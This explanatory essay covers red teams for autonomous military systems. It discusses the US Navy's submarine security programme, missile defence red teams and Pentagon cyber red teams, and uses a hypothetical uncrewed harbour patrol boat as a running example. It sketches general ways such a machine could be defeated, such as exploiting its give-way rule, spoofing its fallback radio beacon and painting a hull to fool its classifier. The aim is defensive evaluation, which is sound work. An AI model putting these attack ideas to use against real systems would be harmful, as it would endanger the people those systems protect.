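# Red teams for autonomous military systems: mission knowledge, independence and continuous testing

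## What a red team does, and why it needs both knowledge and independence

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to attack or challenge its own systems, plans or assumptions and find weaknesses before an enemy or an accident exposes them. The people who build, own or defend what the red team attacks are the blue team. The colours come from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces them to the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel of 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, American planners used red for the Soviet Union.

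In military procurement, the blue side includes a programme office, which manages a system's cost, schedule and requirements. Its managers have reason both to want and to fear a red team's findings, because a serious weakness found late uses up time and money they have already committed.

An autonomous system is a machine, usually uncrewed, that chooses actions within its task without a person directing each one. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act independently and physically in the world, such as a drone that picks its own route around a storm. It excludes simple automatic devices and software that only advises a person, such as a program that suggests a route to a pilot.

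*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorts red teams into three kinds. Surrogate adversaries play the enemy. Some copy a known opponent's tactics and equipment, while others may use any countermeasure that physics and engineering allow, even if no real opponent has thought of it. Devil's advocates attack a plan or an assumption. A commission under Donald Rumsfeld did this in 1998, when it used the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the missile threat. The third kind is usually an advisory board of senior people who give the sponsor independent judgement. Testing a machine that has to work against an opponent mostly requires surrogate adversaries, and from here on "red team" means that kind unless otherwise stated.

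### What the attackers have to know

In a hypothetical case, a navy buys an uncrewed patrol boat to guard the approach to a harbour. The boat uses radar and a camera to find small craft, sorts them with a classifier trained on thousands of pictures, and follows any that seem suspicious. It gives way to civilian traffic and returns home if it loses its radio link. A red team has a month to defeat it.

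Mission knowledge means knowing how, where and against whom the navy will use the boat, and which failures would matter there. A team without it might spend the month breaking into the video feed and correctly report that footage can be stolen, but miss a more serious weakness. Someone who knew the harbour would notice that the boat must give way to fishing vessels. Without any hacking, attackers could send three dinghies across its bow in turn to hold it still while a fourth runs in behind, which would defeat the purpose of having the boat.

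Knowledge of the system covers its design, code and fallback modes. Suppose the boat navigates by a shore radio beacon whenever satellite positioning fails. If testers have never seen the design, they may jam the satellite signal, watch the boat hold its course, and report that it resists jamming. They would not test whether the boat can be misled by a fake beacon signal, which anyone with a cheap transmitter could send.

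A red team also needs to understand the adversary. Naval officers asked to play the enemy may picture a rival navy with expensive jammers, because that is what they would use themselves. The people trying to get past this boat are smugglers with local craft, patience and a relative who works on the fuel dock. The Defense Science Board lists such mirror-imaging among the particular dangers for teams that play an opponent. A team that understands the harbour, the design and the smugglers may still lack anyone who knows the attack technique, in this case how to paint a hull so that the classifier mistakes it for a buoy. If the team tries a tarpaulin instead and it doesn't work, the boat passes the test with that weakness undiscovered.

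A program can give its red team more or less of the system's design, and either choice has drawbacks. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a course from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, says that free access makes the work cheaper and lets the team imitate a sophisticated enemy, but requires the team to be more disciplined about its method. Limited access puts the team under constraints closer to a real opponent's, but the work costs more. The course also says that assessments in which the blue side shares information often uncover more and are more likely to lead to immediate fixes. These are rules of thumb from people who ran a red team, and they are given without figures.

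### What the attackers have to be free of

The terms usually used to describe independence come from independent verification and validation, a related field in which someone other than the developer checks critical software. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written about the Space Shuttle, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook, attributes the same three requirements to the 2012 edition of IEEE Standard 1012, the engineering standard for such checks. Neither text concerns red teams, but the same division applies to them fairly easily.

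Technical independence means that the testers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or separately check any they share with the developers. If the patrol boat's red team uses the builder's simulator, in which waves never hide a low hull, its tests will omit that condition too. NASA reports that problems emerged well into the operation of the Shuttle and the International Space Station, despite the work of the agency's best engineers, and credits new tools and fresh perspectives with finding such problems.

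Managerial independence means that an organisation outside the developer and the programme chooses what to test, how, and when. Without it, a programme manager might cut the night trials because the boat's night camera is running late, even though smugglers come at night. The Defense Science Board gives a real and much larger example from May 1942, when the Japanese fleet war-gamed its plan for Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, overruled the umpires when they ruled against his own side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond to American carriers on its flank, but the answer was vague and nobody followed it up. In the battle, American carriers did appear on the flank.

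Financial independence means the programme doesn't control the testers' budget. The patrol boat's red team lacks it, so when the engine goes over budget, the manager covers the gap with the team's last three weeks of funding. By then the team has reported the weak beacon and the builder has changed it. Nobody has suppressed the finding, but the change is never retested.

Red teams vary in how independent they are. The form the National Academies call classical has all three freedoms, as on the Navy's Trident submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote software and a separate one checked it. In the embedded form, which is the least independent, the checkers sit with the developers, share their checklists and report to the same managers. This lets them give faster feedback, but they risk approving a bad group decision without realising it. The Air Force told the Academies' committee that the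 farther a checking team stood from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, offers concrete tests of independence, though he wrote them for company boards and nobody has yet tried them out. By these tests, a red team has lost its independence if it reports to the plan's owner, if management can narrow the scope after work has begun or edit the findings, or if the team cannot report a refusal of access as a finding in itself. The last condition is easy to overlook, but if the programme would not show the team the beacon, the navy ought to hear about it.

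### Captured or ignored

The Defense Science Board's central claim is that red teaming is hard largely because a team must balance independence against interaction. Several of the typical failures it lists come from having too little of one or the other. Without enough independence, a team can be captured by the bureaucracy or can shape its work to what it thinks the sponsor would like to hear. A team with too little interaction can be so far from the decision makers that its work has no effect, or can talk so little with the blue side that engineers dismiss it as another sideline critic, of which the Board said the Pentagon already had plenty.

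Other failures on the list have less to do with distance. Some teams do not take the assignment seriously, and members of the Board's task force recalled rarely receiving a clear objective when they served on red teams. Some teams leak their findings and lose the decision makers' confidence. Others are too weak, perhaps because they lack money, to give the blue side an interesting problem.

In missile defence, the responsible agency and its predecessors had run red teams of both sorts for almost two decades. One sort worked out what decoys and other countermeasures an enemy might build, and had hardly any contact with the blue side. The agency evaluated its system against these threats but designed it around the ones that intelligence supplied, and the red teams' work had little effect on the programme. In one long-running effort, groups of about half a dozen young officers and civilian engineers,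 with no classified information, built countermeasures using commercial electronics and standard machine tools. Several of these countermeasures flew in tests, but the Board could not tell whether the programme had changed much as a result. The other sort of team looked for weaknesses to exploit in the defence system itself. This required continuous, detailed exchanges with the engineers, which seemed to the Board hard to set up and harder to sustain.

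Yet the Rumsfeld commission, which Congress created by law and which was entirely outside the agency, perhaps did more than any other outside effort to change the programme's management. Its distance from the engineers did not make it irrelevant, presumably because it was close to people with power.

This makes the trade-off look less rigid than the Board's phrase suggests. An organisation can give a team deep access to the design and its engineers while having it report to someone outside the programme. The Navy's missile submarine security programme did both. The National Academies recommend that checkers present their findings to the developers and the system's managers at the same time, which leaves little opportunity for anyone to soften them before they reach the managers. Some tension remains whatever the reporting line, because testers who work with the same engineers for two years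 become their colleagues and find it harder to write that their boat is unsafe.

The Board says that effective red teams depend first on the culture of the organisation, and that the organisations most in need of red teaming are often hostile to it. A team also needs what the Board calls top cover, which is senior support that protects its independence and gets its findings a serious hearing, without any promise that the sponsor will accept them. Staffing takes unusual care because many talented people lack the temperament, and the Board particularly values imagination. Managers who call the team in late have already spent the money, but a heavy-handed attack on an early idea can kill something promising. The Board based these findings on briefings and its members' experience. They are informed judgement, because the Board did not compare programmes that had red teams with similar ones that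 lacked them.

### Why one attack is not enough

An organisation might reasonably attack a simple machine once, fix the flaws it finds and stop there. An anti-lock brake, for example, compares a sensor reading with a threshold, so engineers can test most of what it will ever do. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) explain why one round of testing is not enough for more complex autonomous systems in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study from a non-profit institute that advises the Pentagon. Such a system's behaviour depends on its current inputs, its memory, the mission and the actions available to it. The combinations multiply so fast that testers cannot cover even a representative sample, a problem known as state-space explosion.

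If testers describe the patrol boat's surroundings with ten conditions (light, sea state, rain, traffic and so on) and allow each only five settings, they get 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Testing each combination for ten minutes at sea would take about 186 years. A simulator running a thousand times faster would take a little over two months, but the ten conditions leave out what the boat saw five minutes earlier and anything the testers forgot to list.

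Random sampling does not solve this problem, because it requires knowing how often each situation will arise. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers of autonomous systems usually won't know this, even before an enemy starts deliberately choosing difficult situations. They recommend searching for problem areas instead, using instruments that show whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or the choice of action. This is another reason to give a red team knowledge of the system's internal workings.

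Learned components make the red team's job harder. The boat's classifier learned its behaviour from training pictures, and nobody can tell from the code how it will treat a hull unlike any of them. Boats with the same design and training are also likely to share failures, so a paint scheme that fools one may fool the whole flotilla on the same night. Software updates change the system the red team attacked, and a machine that keeps learning after it enters service changes even without updates. The smugglers also watch and adapt. An attack that failed in March against the old software is therefore weak evidence about September, apart from the statistical question of how much any failed attack proves. These are reasons for continuous self-attack, in which an organisation repeats red teaming through design, fielding and every later change.

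### Neighbouring methods, and when a red team is the wrong tool

Red teaming overlaps with two older activities, requirements checking and hazard analysis. Requirements checking tests whether the machine does what its specification demands. Hazard analysis starts from the harms people want to avoid and works back to the conditions that could produce them, whether or not an enemy is involved. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists adversarial testing separately from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a form of hazard analysis.

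Suppose the patrol boat must stop within fifty metres of detecting an obstacle. The requirements tester measures the stopping distance. The hazard analyst asks what happens if the radar's message reaches the controller two seconds late. The red team tows a cheap decoy across the channel and can make the boat stop wherever the team chooses, even though the boat meets its requirement every time.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier warning by Wood and Duggan that red teaming is not an audit, and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This is a reason not to expect a certificate from a red team, even though a requirements check can end in one.

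Robbins and colleagues define red teaming as authorised, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes. They use five sayings to explain why developers cannot do it themselves, including "You Find What You Look For" and "You Can't Say Your Baby is Ugly". The other three concern recognising a flaw when one sees it, searching in the wrong places, and losing sight of the whole among the details. The course slides list the sayings without explanation, but they seem to mix problems of motive with problems of knowledge. Pride in their own work can keep developers from admitting its flaws, a problem that any outsider avoids. But an outsider who has never seen a patrol boat is less able than its builder to recognise a flaw in it.

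The same course warns programme managers that red teaming may be a poor choice if the security problems are already known, an attack would have negligible consequences, a fixed test or tool could do the job, certification would suffice, or the organisation is not prepared for an extreme answer. It also advises caution where the operating environment is unknown because it is new or because there are too many environments, as is the case for many autonomous machines. But the course recommends red teaming for new uses with unknown consequences, and it says the greatest benefits often come from attacking prototypes or even early design documents. Taken together, this advice probably means that a manager should pick a few definite missions before bringing in a red team.

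Since about 2023 the term has also had a narrower meaning. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teaming now mostly looks for flaws in individual models, such as prompts that produce harmful text, and neglects the larger system of people, software and circumstances around them. Feffer and colleagues examined six public exercises on language models and found no agreement on scope, method or criteria for success. In some, participants short of time kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues accept that the practice has value, but say that offering it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

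A model-level team testing the patrol boat would show that the classifier mistakes a painted dinghy for a buoy. Whether the dinghy then reaches the harbour depends on the radar, the rule for following contacts, and whether the sailor monitoring from shore trusts the label on the screen. Model-level tests are still useful because they are easy to repeat after each update and can reveal flaws in the classifier that are worth knowing about. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming at both levels and at every stage from the first idea to retirement. They acknowledge that cybersecurity's methods may not transfer fully to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic.

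## The US Navy's missile submarine security programme

A ballistic missile submarine deters a nuclear attack only if the enemy cannot find and sink it first. When the US Navy began sending such submarines on patrol in 1960, Atlantic Fleet orders ranked radio reception first, missile readiness second and staying undetected third, according to *SSBN Security* (1996), a history by Rozmus, an analyst who worked on the security programme from its start. In 1968 the Navy made staying undetected the first priority. By then Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had made the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack the standard for judging every nuclear force.

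A Defense Science Board task force concluded that the country lacked the data and the physical understanding to estimate the threat to its missile submarines from future Soviet detection methods. In October 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, proposed a separate budget line for the problem. The Navy already had experts in hunting submarines, and hiding them involved much the same technology, but Foster thought that people who worked on both would gradually favour one at the expense of the other. He also expected separate groups to compete with each other.

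The Navy gave the work to the office that had developed its Polaris missile and to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. According to the second part of Rozmus's history, the Navy chose them partly because they knew the submarines and missiles intimately and had never done anti-submarine research. The laboratory had a team by 1969, though *APL's Submarine Security Program* (Holmboe and Seymour, 1992) puts the official start in 1971. Its instructions were to leave "no stone unturned" and not to worry much about cost.

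### Arguing from physics

The submarine programme started from the traces a submarine leaves in the sea, such as sound, magnetic disturbance, heat, a wake and the glow of disturbed plankton, and examined how far physics would let anyone detect them. It could therefore study a sensor even if the Soviet Union did not have it, whereas an ordinary threat estimate starts from what intelligence agencies have seen the enemy build.

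For each trace, researchers described the effect, worked out what kind of sensor might detect it, and measured both the submarine's signal and the ocean's background noise. They used both measurements to estimate the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms, because even a strong signal is little use to a hunter if the sea often produces similar ones. They could abandon an idea at any stage, but they did not consider a promising one settled until they had tested it at full scale at sea. Some investigations took more than ten years. If a threat proved real, the programme could develop a countermeasure, change the submarines' tactics or ask the intelligence agencies to look for signs of such a sensor.

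Some of the useful results were negative. People had noticed infrared "scars" on the sea surface where submarines had passed. The programme traced them to the wake of the small wings on the submarine's tower and showed that the underwater waves a submarine sets off leave no detectable infrared trace. Rear Admiral Wertheim, who ran the missile office in the 1970s, explained why such work was worth funding: "In the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat."

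Other red teams try to think like a particular enemy. In *Red Teaming*, Sandoz (2001) drew on his experience leading the red team in a military experiment on finding mobile missile launchers. He wanted such teams to adopt an adversary's world view and keep adapting during play. He distinguished threats for which there is evidence, threats that are technically feasible, and threats from an enemy who adapts in unexpected ways. In Kosovo, Serb forces adapted in ways that a study of radar physics would not have predicted. They put out decoys and used their air defences only sporadically, which preserved the defences and kept NATO aircraft so high that their bombing was less accurate.

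The submarine programme's method assesses technical feasibility well. It also largely avoids mirror-imaging, because a hull's magnetic field is the same whoever measures it. But it can miss an enemy who doesn't rely on physical detection, and Rozmus admits that this happened. John Walker, a spy, worked for three years in the submarine operations centre in Norfolk, and the programme had not adequately considered what would follow if secret operational data leaked. A red team told to imitate Soviet intelligence officers might well have thought of recruiting someone in that office.

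### How the work changed

In the programme's early years, its analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would attack by surprise and that the United States would respond with one massive retaliation. They assumed the Soviet Union would spend whatever it took to find the submarines at sea, but did not consider that it might sink them one by one over weeks. Around 1980, American planners began to require nuclear forces that could survive a long conventional war first. The programme did not assess that case until 1985 and 1986, when it used existing Soviet forces or those the intelligence agencies projected. It found potentially serious weaknesses in how the submarines operated, and a new project rewrote their procedures. The Defense Science Board also dates a shift towards evaluating intelligence findings to the mid-1980s.

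These weaknesses came from the mission. The submarines' concept of operations still assumed the short war, and although the team knew the submarines extremely well, it took several years to test that concept against the longer war.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the programme shifted its focus to security in port and to terrorism and other threats to the submarines. The Board says planners had once measured the survival time they needed in hours, and now measured it in days or months. The fleet was also due to shrink to 14 submarines, compared with 41 earlier in the Cold War, which made losing one more serious. McHugh, a naval officer who managed the programme until 1998, describes a review of whether the force's basic assumptions still suited the period, which led to new assumptions. By then an electronic log recorded how each submarine operated throughout every patrol, and each crew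 received a detailed report afterwards.

Methods that work for finding one's own submarines also work for finding another country's. The Board calls the Navy's anti-submarine programmes a "shadow" customer for the findings, and McHugh says the unclassified successes mattered as much to the submarine hunters as to the missile submarines. This probably helped the programme keep its support, since its work had value even when it found nothing wrong. The overlap also weakened the separation Foster had wanted. During the 1980s the Applied Physics Laboratory began to support the Navy's anti-submarine surveillance as well, so one institution was again working on both hiding submarines and finding them.

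### The seven principles

The Board credits seven principles with keeping the programme effective for so long. One is a strong and widely acknowledged national purpose. A red team costs money and embarrasses people, and it is harder to cut or ignore when everyone agrees that failure would be a disaster.

Stable and adequate funding made the ten-year investigations possible. Rozmus reported that funding had fallen substantially by 1996, but the programme has survived. The U.S. Navy's budget document *SSBN Security Tech Program* (2012) lists about $34 million for 2011, and HigherGov's compilation of budget data, *SSBN Security Technology Program*, lists a request of $63.3 million for 2026. That budget line now also funds work on attack submarines and seabed infrastructure.

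The Board also lists highly competent people. The programme hired specialists wherever it found them, and over its first 26 years it used more than 150 companies, universities and laboratories.

Another principle is that the red team should work closely with the intelligence agencies without being subordinate to them. Naval intelligence reconstructed the track of every patrol and searched for any Soviet ship, submarine or aircraft that might have been near it. Rozmus says this uncovered attempts to find the submarines during the Cold War, but none that succeeded. A subordinate red team might have studied only the sensors that the agencies already knew about.

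The fifth is access to the details of the target programme, which the Board calls vital in this case. Laboratory staff went to sea in the submarines and studied their operating habits. The weaknesses they found included particular tones in the submarines' noise, contaminants in the wake, brief sounds and the routines for raising periscopes and masts. An outsider with good sonar might have found the tones, but would have had trouble learning the periscope routines. According to Rozmus, the Navy introduced equipment or tactics to reduce each risk.

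The Board adds that, in general, the sponsor can treat access as a "control variable" and set it to suit the question. A team that knows only public information can show what a foreign government might work out from a distance. If that team finds nothing, the sponsor still does not know what a spy or a better-informed enemy could do.

The sixth is independence to criticise. The laboratory had no anti-submarine research of its own to defend when it started, but it already knew the submarines from its work on the original Polaris team. From 1985 it also led the development of prototype countermeasures, so the people who judged the weaknesses also helped develop the remedies. Outside reviewers offered some protection against this. The Defense Science Board, the CIA, the Secretary of Defense's office and the JASONs, a group of scientists who advise the government, all examined parts of the work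 at different times. Rozmus says none of them refuted its conclusions.

The last principle is that the team answers directly to a senior official who is outside the submarine programme's management line and has the power to order corrections. Such an official can hear a finding before the programme's managers soften it. The power to order corrections matters just as much, because without it an independent team can report problems but can't get them fixed.

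The programme's history fits this principle less neatly than the Board's wording implies. The missile office itself managed the work until 1983, when the Navy moved it to the submarine warfare branch of the Chief of Naval Operations' staff. The Board does not name the senior official it has in mind. In the early years, the Secretary of Defense's office, an assistant secretary of the Navy, the Chief of Naval Operations and the Board itself watched the laboratory's work. This suggests that a red team can function inside an office with a stake in the result if enough powerful people outside it are paying attention, though one case cannot establish that.

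### The missile defence teams

The missile defence red teams that the Board examined in the same report achieved less. The Board gives little detail about their reporting lines, but most belonged to the agency whose system they challenged.

| Red team | Who set it up or ran it | Access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine security programme | Missile office, then Navy staff | Submarines, crews and patrol records | New equipment and tactics, mostly secret |
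| Teams designing enemy countermeasures | Missile defence agency | Hardly any contact with the engineers | Little effect on the programme |
| Teams seeking weaknesses in the defence system | Missile defence agency | Detailed exchanges, hard to sustain | No specific change described |
| Young engineers building countermeasures | Missile defence agency | No classified information | Successful flight tests, unclear effect |
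| British citizens only | Missile defence agency | Unclassified US sources and any foreign ones | No specific change described |
| Rumsfeld commission | Congress | The intelligence agencies' data | Easier acceptance of later red team work |

The agency had good reasons to restrict access in at least two of these cases. It set up the young engineers' project after a 1992 Board task force worried that planners were neglecting crude countermeasures. Engineers with classified knowledge would have been poor judges of what an enemy could do without it. The British team tested how much a foreign country could learn about the system without contact with its builders.

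Low access therefore does not explain why so little followed. The agency designed its system around threats identified by intelligence, so a team could show that a cheap decoy worked without anyone having to redesign the interceptor. The agency's director later tried to bring the red and blue teams together on a few critical issues through a prominent white team, which manages the exchange between them. From the start, the submarine programme was not bound by standard intelligence estimates. According to the Board, these estimates rarely went far beyond what analysts had already seen, and the Rumsfeld commission helped free later red teams from them.

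Some of the difference in results may come from differences between the two programmes rather than from how their red teams were organised. Missile defence was publicly controversial and still under development, whereas the submarines were already at sea and hardly anyone in government disputed their purpose.

### How far to trust the case

Most of the evidence for the programme's success comes from people who worked on it. Rozmus helped to set it up, McHugh managed it, and Holmboe and Seymour ran parts of it at the laboratory. Foster, whose memorandum started it, sat on the 2003 task force that presented it as a success. Their involvement doesn't make their accounts false, and Rozmus is frank about Walker. But McHugh says the results and even the topics of most of its acoustic and other detection studies remain highly classified, so outsiders cannot count the weaknesses the programme missed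 or check how quickly the Navy fixed the ones it found.

The lack of known Soviet successes is also weaker evidence for the programme than it looks. The submarines may have been safe mainly because they were quiet and the ocean is large. If so, the programme confirmed their safety more than it improved it. That confirmation would still have been useful, because the Navy could say little about the submarines' safety in 1968.

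The Board also drew its principles from a programme that had lasted. Other programmes may have had good people, wide access and a senior sponsor and still collapsed after a change of leadership, but the Board did not look for them. The seven principles are a plausible account of what helped, but they do not show which ones another sponsor could do without.

### What software could copy

In 2017 the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* called the submarine programme a "first-cut template" for a permanent cyber red team. The team would attack nuclear, long-range strike and offensive cyber systems, would be independent of the people who owned each mission, and would examine future systems before the Pentagon invested in them. The Board wanted the National Security Agency to run it and the Secretary of Defense to receive quarterly reports. The U.S. Code's *Strategic cybersecurity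 program* now provides for a programme with nearly the same name as the one the Board proposed. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, its supporting office is inside the National Security Agency.

A sponsor can copy much of the programme's organisation by ordering that the red team be funded separately and report to someone who can stop a release. Access should be easier than it was for the Navy, because a software team can work on a complete copy of the code without going to sea. The records an autonomous machine keeps of its own missions can take the place of patrol logs. A shared sense of national purpose is harder to create, and a harbour patrol boat will never have the standing of the nuclear deterrent.

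Findings about software cannot stay useful for as long as the submarine programme's findings did. The Navy expected advanced technology to take five to ten years to reach the fleet, so a ten-year study of wakes could still be useful when it ended. An update can change a patrol boat's behaviour overnight, which may invalidate the red team's latest results, and physics does not limit the number of possible programming errors. Rapid change does have one advantage. The Board pointed out in 2017 that if the defenders alter a system faster than an enemy can plan and build an attack, the attack may no longer work.

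Physics still limits what the patrol boat's camera can see through fog and how strong a false beacon must be to drown out the real one. Findings about these limits should remain valid after most software updates, and a red team could study them as patiently as the Navy studied wakes. But it would have to retest the classifier and the navigation code with every release.

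## Pentagon cyber red teams and the shortage of them

Pentagon cyber red teams are groups of soldiers, civilians or contractors who break into the Department of Defense's networks and weapons as an enemy would, then report how they did it. They work for many customers and usually have a week or two with each, whereas the submarine security programme spent decades on one kind of target.

Much of what the public knows about these teams comes from one of their customers, the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, an abbreviation used for both the office and its director). DOT&E oversees operational testing, in which an agency separate from the developer tries a system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works in use. Developmental testing comes earlier, while engineers are still designing the system, and looks for faults and departures from the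 specification. DOT&E reports to Congress every year. Most of the systems in *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its report for fiscal 2018 (the year to September 2018), are networks and crewed weapons, but the chapter's list of completed cyber tests includes the uncrewed aircraft Fire Scout, Triton and Gray Eagle.

### Who may attack a military network

A careless red team could crash a system that people depend on, or distract defenders from a real intruder. *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction that governs the teams, therefore requires several permissions. The head of a military service or defence agency first nominates a group. The National Security Agency (NSA) then evaluates whether the group can imitate an adversary with minimal risk to the network. An older Department directive already required the NSA to run a certification programme for red teams. If the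 group passes, the NSA recommends it to Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, which accredits it to work across the boundaries between the Department's networks. Even an accredited team needs authorisation for each event from the official responsible for the network.

Certification and accreditation depend on general skill and safety, so a red team could have both and know nothing about harbour patrols. It would have to learn about the patrol boat after being booked.

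Under the instruction, every team should fill three roles. As a tester, the team attacks a system that the military is still buying, and may work openly alongside the system's owners. As an assessor, it attacks a live network while only a few insiders, called trusted agents, know what it is doing. As an aggressor, it plays the enemy in an exercise, at a pace that suits the trainees. Testing new weapons therefore competes with exercises and live network assessments for the same teams' time.

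A programme office or test agency can usually book a team directly. If the work might overlap with the military's own cyber forces, the request goes to Cyber Command. The services fund their teams' people, training and tools, while DOT&E provides money for red teams in major exercises. A team therefore has some financial independence from the programme office, but less from its service, which may be paying for both the team and the boat it tests.

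Cyber Command also issues Standing Ground Rules for the teams. The 2024 instruction sets several limits on their work. A team may not operate on another organisation's part of the network without Cyber Command's explicit authorisation, and its tools must comply with Cyber Command's safeguards. It must report its activity so that headquarters can distinguish it from a real attack. Trusted agents sign non-disclosure agreements and may not tell the defenders when an operation starts or which machines it will target. In an exercise, the team may disrupt operations only as far as the exercise controllers allow.

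One of the rules requires defenders to destroy their technical records of the red team's internet addresses and signatures after the event, and to unblock those addresses. Otherwise they could do well in the next test just by recognising the red team's computers.

### The cooperative test and the adversarial assessment

A system normally faces two operational cyber tests. DOT&E (2014) described the first as an open, cooperative examination meant to identify all significant vulnerabilities. The testers read documents, inspect the equipment, interview staff, scan the software automatically and try passwords. In the second, the adversarial assessment, a test agency has an NSA-certified red team attack the system as an enemy would, using several routes consistent with the threat intelligence. A handbook from OPTEVFOR (2025), the Navy's operational test force, lists the same two tests in the same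 order, after a briefing and a coordination visit.

Doing the cooperative test first saves time for the red team, which is scarcer. On the patrol boat, cooperative testers might find that the maintenance port still has its factory password. They might also learn from the manuals that the boat follows a shore beacon when satellite navigation fails. The builder can change the password before the red team arrives, and if the testers pass on what they learned about the beacon, the red team can spend its week building a false one.

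Tying the attacks to known threats keeps the test relevant and makes it harder for a programme office to dismiss a result as unrealistic. But it also gives the red team less freedom than the submarine programme had to study threats that nobody had yet observed. If intelligence analysts have no report of smugglers faking beacons, the red team may have trouble justifying a test of that attack.

According to DOT&E's 2018 chapter, the tests focus on whether units can complete their missions under cyber attack. Besides showing that it could access the shore station, the red team would have to find out whether it could make the patrol boat leave its post and whether the sailor on watch would notice.

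### From a finding to a repair

When the work ends, the red team sends the organisation that requested it a detailed report of the vulnerabilities, the methods of attack and any effects on the mission. The organisation must then write a plan for how and when it will correct each problem. A chief information security officer above the programme tracks the findings and reports them to Cyber Command, the NSA and, where required, DOT&E. Cyber Command is supposed to follow each finding until it is resolved.

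After a Navy test, a board scores the data and the test force delivers the data to DOT&E, which makes it harder for a programme office to hide a bad result. DOT&E oversees only designated programmes, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 90 of the 173 programmes on the office's oversight list came off after a 2025 order that made cuts to it.

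The Pentagon wrote this instruction partly to address gaps identified in its Inspector General's March 2020 audit and in an assessment ordered by Congress, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024). The instruction emphasises recording and tracking findings, probably because some had been lost after the red teams left. It also lets an organisation accept a weakness instead of repairing it, provided it documents the decision. This is sensible for trivial flaws, but it means that a system with complete paperwork may still have unrepaired weaknesses.

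DOT&E prefers a cycle it calls "find-fix-verify". The red team finds a weakness, the owner fixes it, and the assessors return to check that the fix works. In fiscal 2018 an assessment of a major command found several vulnerabilities that could affect its missions. Its leaders reported the problem to their superiors and made repairs a top priority. Within 60 days the command had fixed every vulnerability and the assessors had verified the fixes.

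DOT&E described this speed as an objective for all its assessments, so it was presumably not typical. A command can often repair a network by changing settings and permissions, but the builder of the patrol boat might need new navigation software, a different receiver and more sea trials. Verifying a fix also requires a second visit from people who can attack the system. If a fully booked team has no time for one, the altered beacon goes to sea without a retest.

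### Persistent Cyber Operations

DOT&E also sponsors longer attacks called Persistent Cyber Operations, in which a red team may stay in a network for months. The team can explore quietly, gain higher privileges, move between machines and choose when to cause disruption. A team that has to show results within two weeks may need to move faster and act more conspicuously, and it is less likely to find subtle weaknesses.

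DOT&E's fiscal 2023 *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes the largest example with published details. For about six months, three red teams worked against the networks of several headquarters and their subordinate units, using real intelligence to choose specific targets. The operation supported an exercise at Indo-Pacific Command and another at Transportation Command. In such operations, the long-running teams hand their access to the exercise red teams, who can then start from inside the network as a patient enemy would.

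In fiscal 2022 DOT&E began organising these operations around selected missions, which may cross several commands, instead of mainly by the commands' geographic regions. A team following fuel from a depot to a ship, for instance, could find a weakness that belongs to neither of the headquarters involved. This approach brings the teams closer to the kind of mission knowledge that the submarine researchers gained by going to sea.

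This was an early military form of continuous self-attack, but it differed in two ways from what an autonomous machine would need. It mostly covered networks already in service at military headquarters, although one operation examined the networks on which the Missile Defense Agency develops its system. It was also less continuous than its name implies. In 2023, DOT&E planned to make every combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a function) eligible for one operation a year on its primary missions. On that schedule, if the patrol boat received new software every month, eleven of its twelve updates each year would go out between visits.

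### Eight years of shortage

Demand already exceeded supply in fiscal 2018. DOT&E monitored more than 70 operational cyber tests across 38 programmes that year, more than in any earlier year. One Army red team took part in more than 200 events, or almost four a week. It met or exceeded its objectives in most of them, but DOT&E saw a growing number of cases where it needed more time. Defences had improved, and the team had too little time to prepare attacks typical of the enemy it was playing. No red team was available for several other assessments.

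DOT&E's later reports, *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 and *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022, describe the same problem. The table covers events that DOT&E supported for commands and services, not tests of new weapons.

| Fiscal year | Events | Persistent operations | DOT&E's account of the red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 54 | A limited number, for several commands | The best teams had too many bookings, and experts were leaving for industry |
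| 2021 | 45 | Six commands, but more "part-time" than persistent | Teams could not routinely imitate sophisticated enemies |
| 2022 | 49 | Six | Experienced operators were leaving rapidly |
| 2023 | 50 | Seven commands | Replacing the lost experts would take many years |

The number of events hardly changed while the complaints continued. DOT&E may have protected its own bookings while other customers went without, or the teams may have attended as many events but done less at each. The published counts can't distinguish these explanations because they leave out unfilled requests. The 2024 instruction requires the services to report their unmet requests each year, which would be a better measure of the shortage.

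DOT&E also has a stake in the issue, because it relies on the teams, pays for some of their work and wants the Pentagon to spend more on them. Its public reports describe the shortage mostly in words and do not give numbers of staff or vacancies. But DOT&E has complained about the shortage consistently and has cited specific failures, such as assessments that had no red team.

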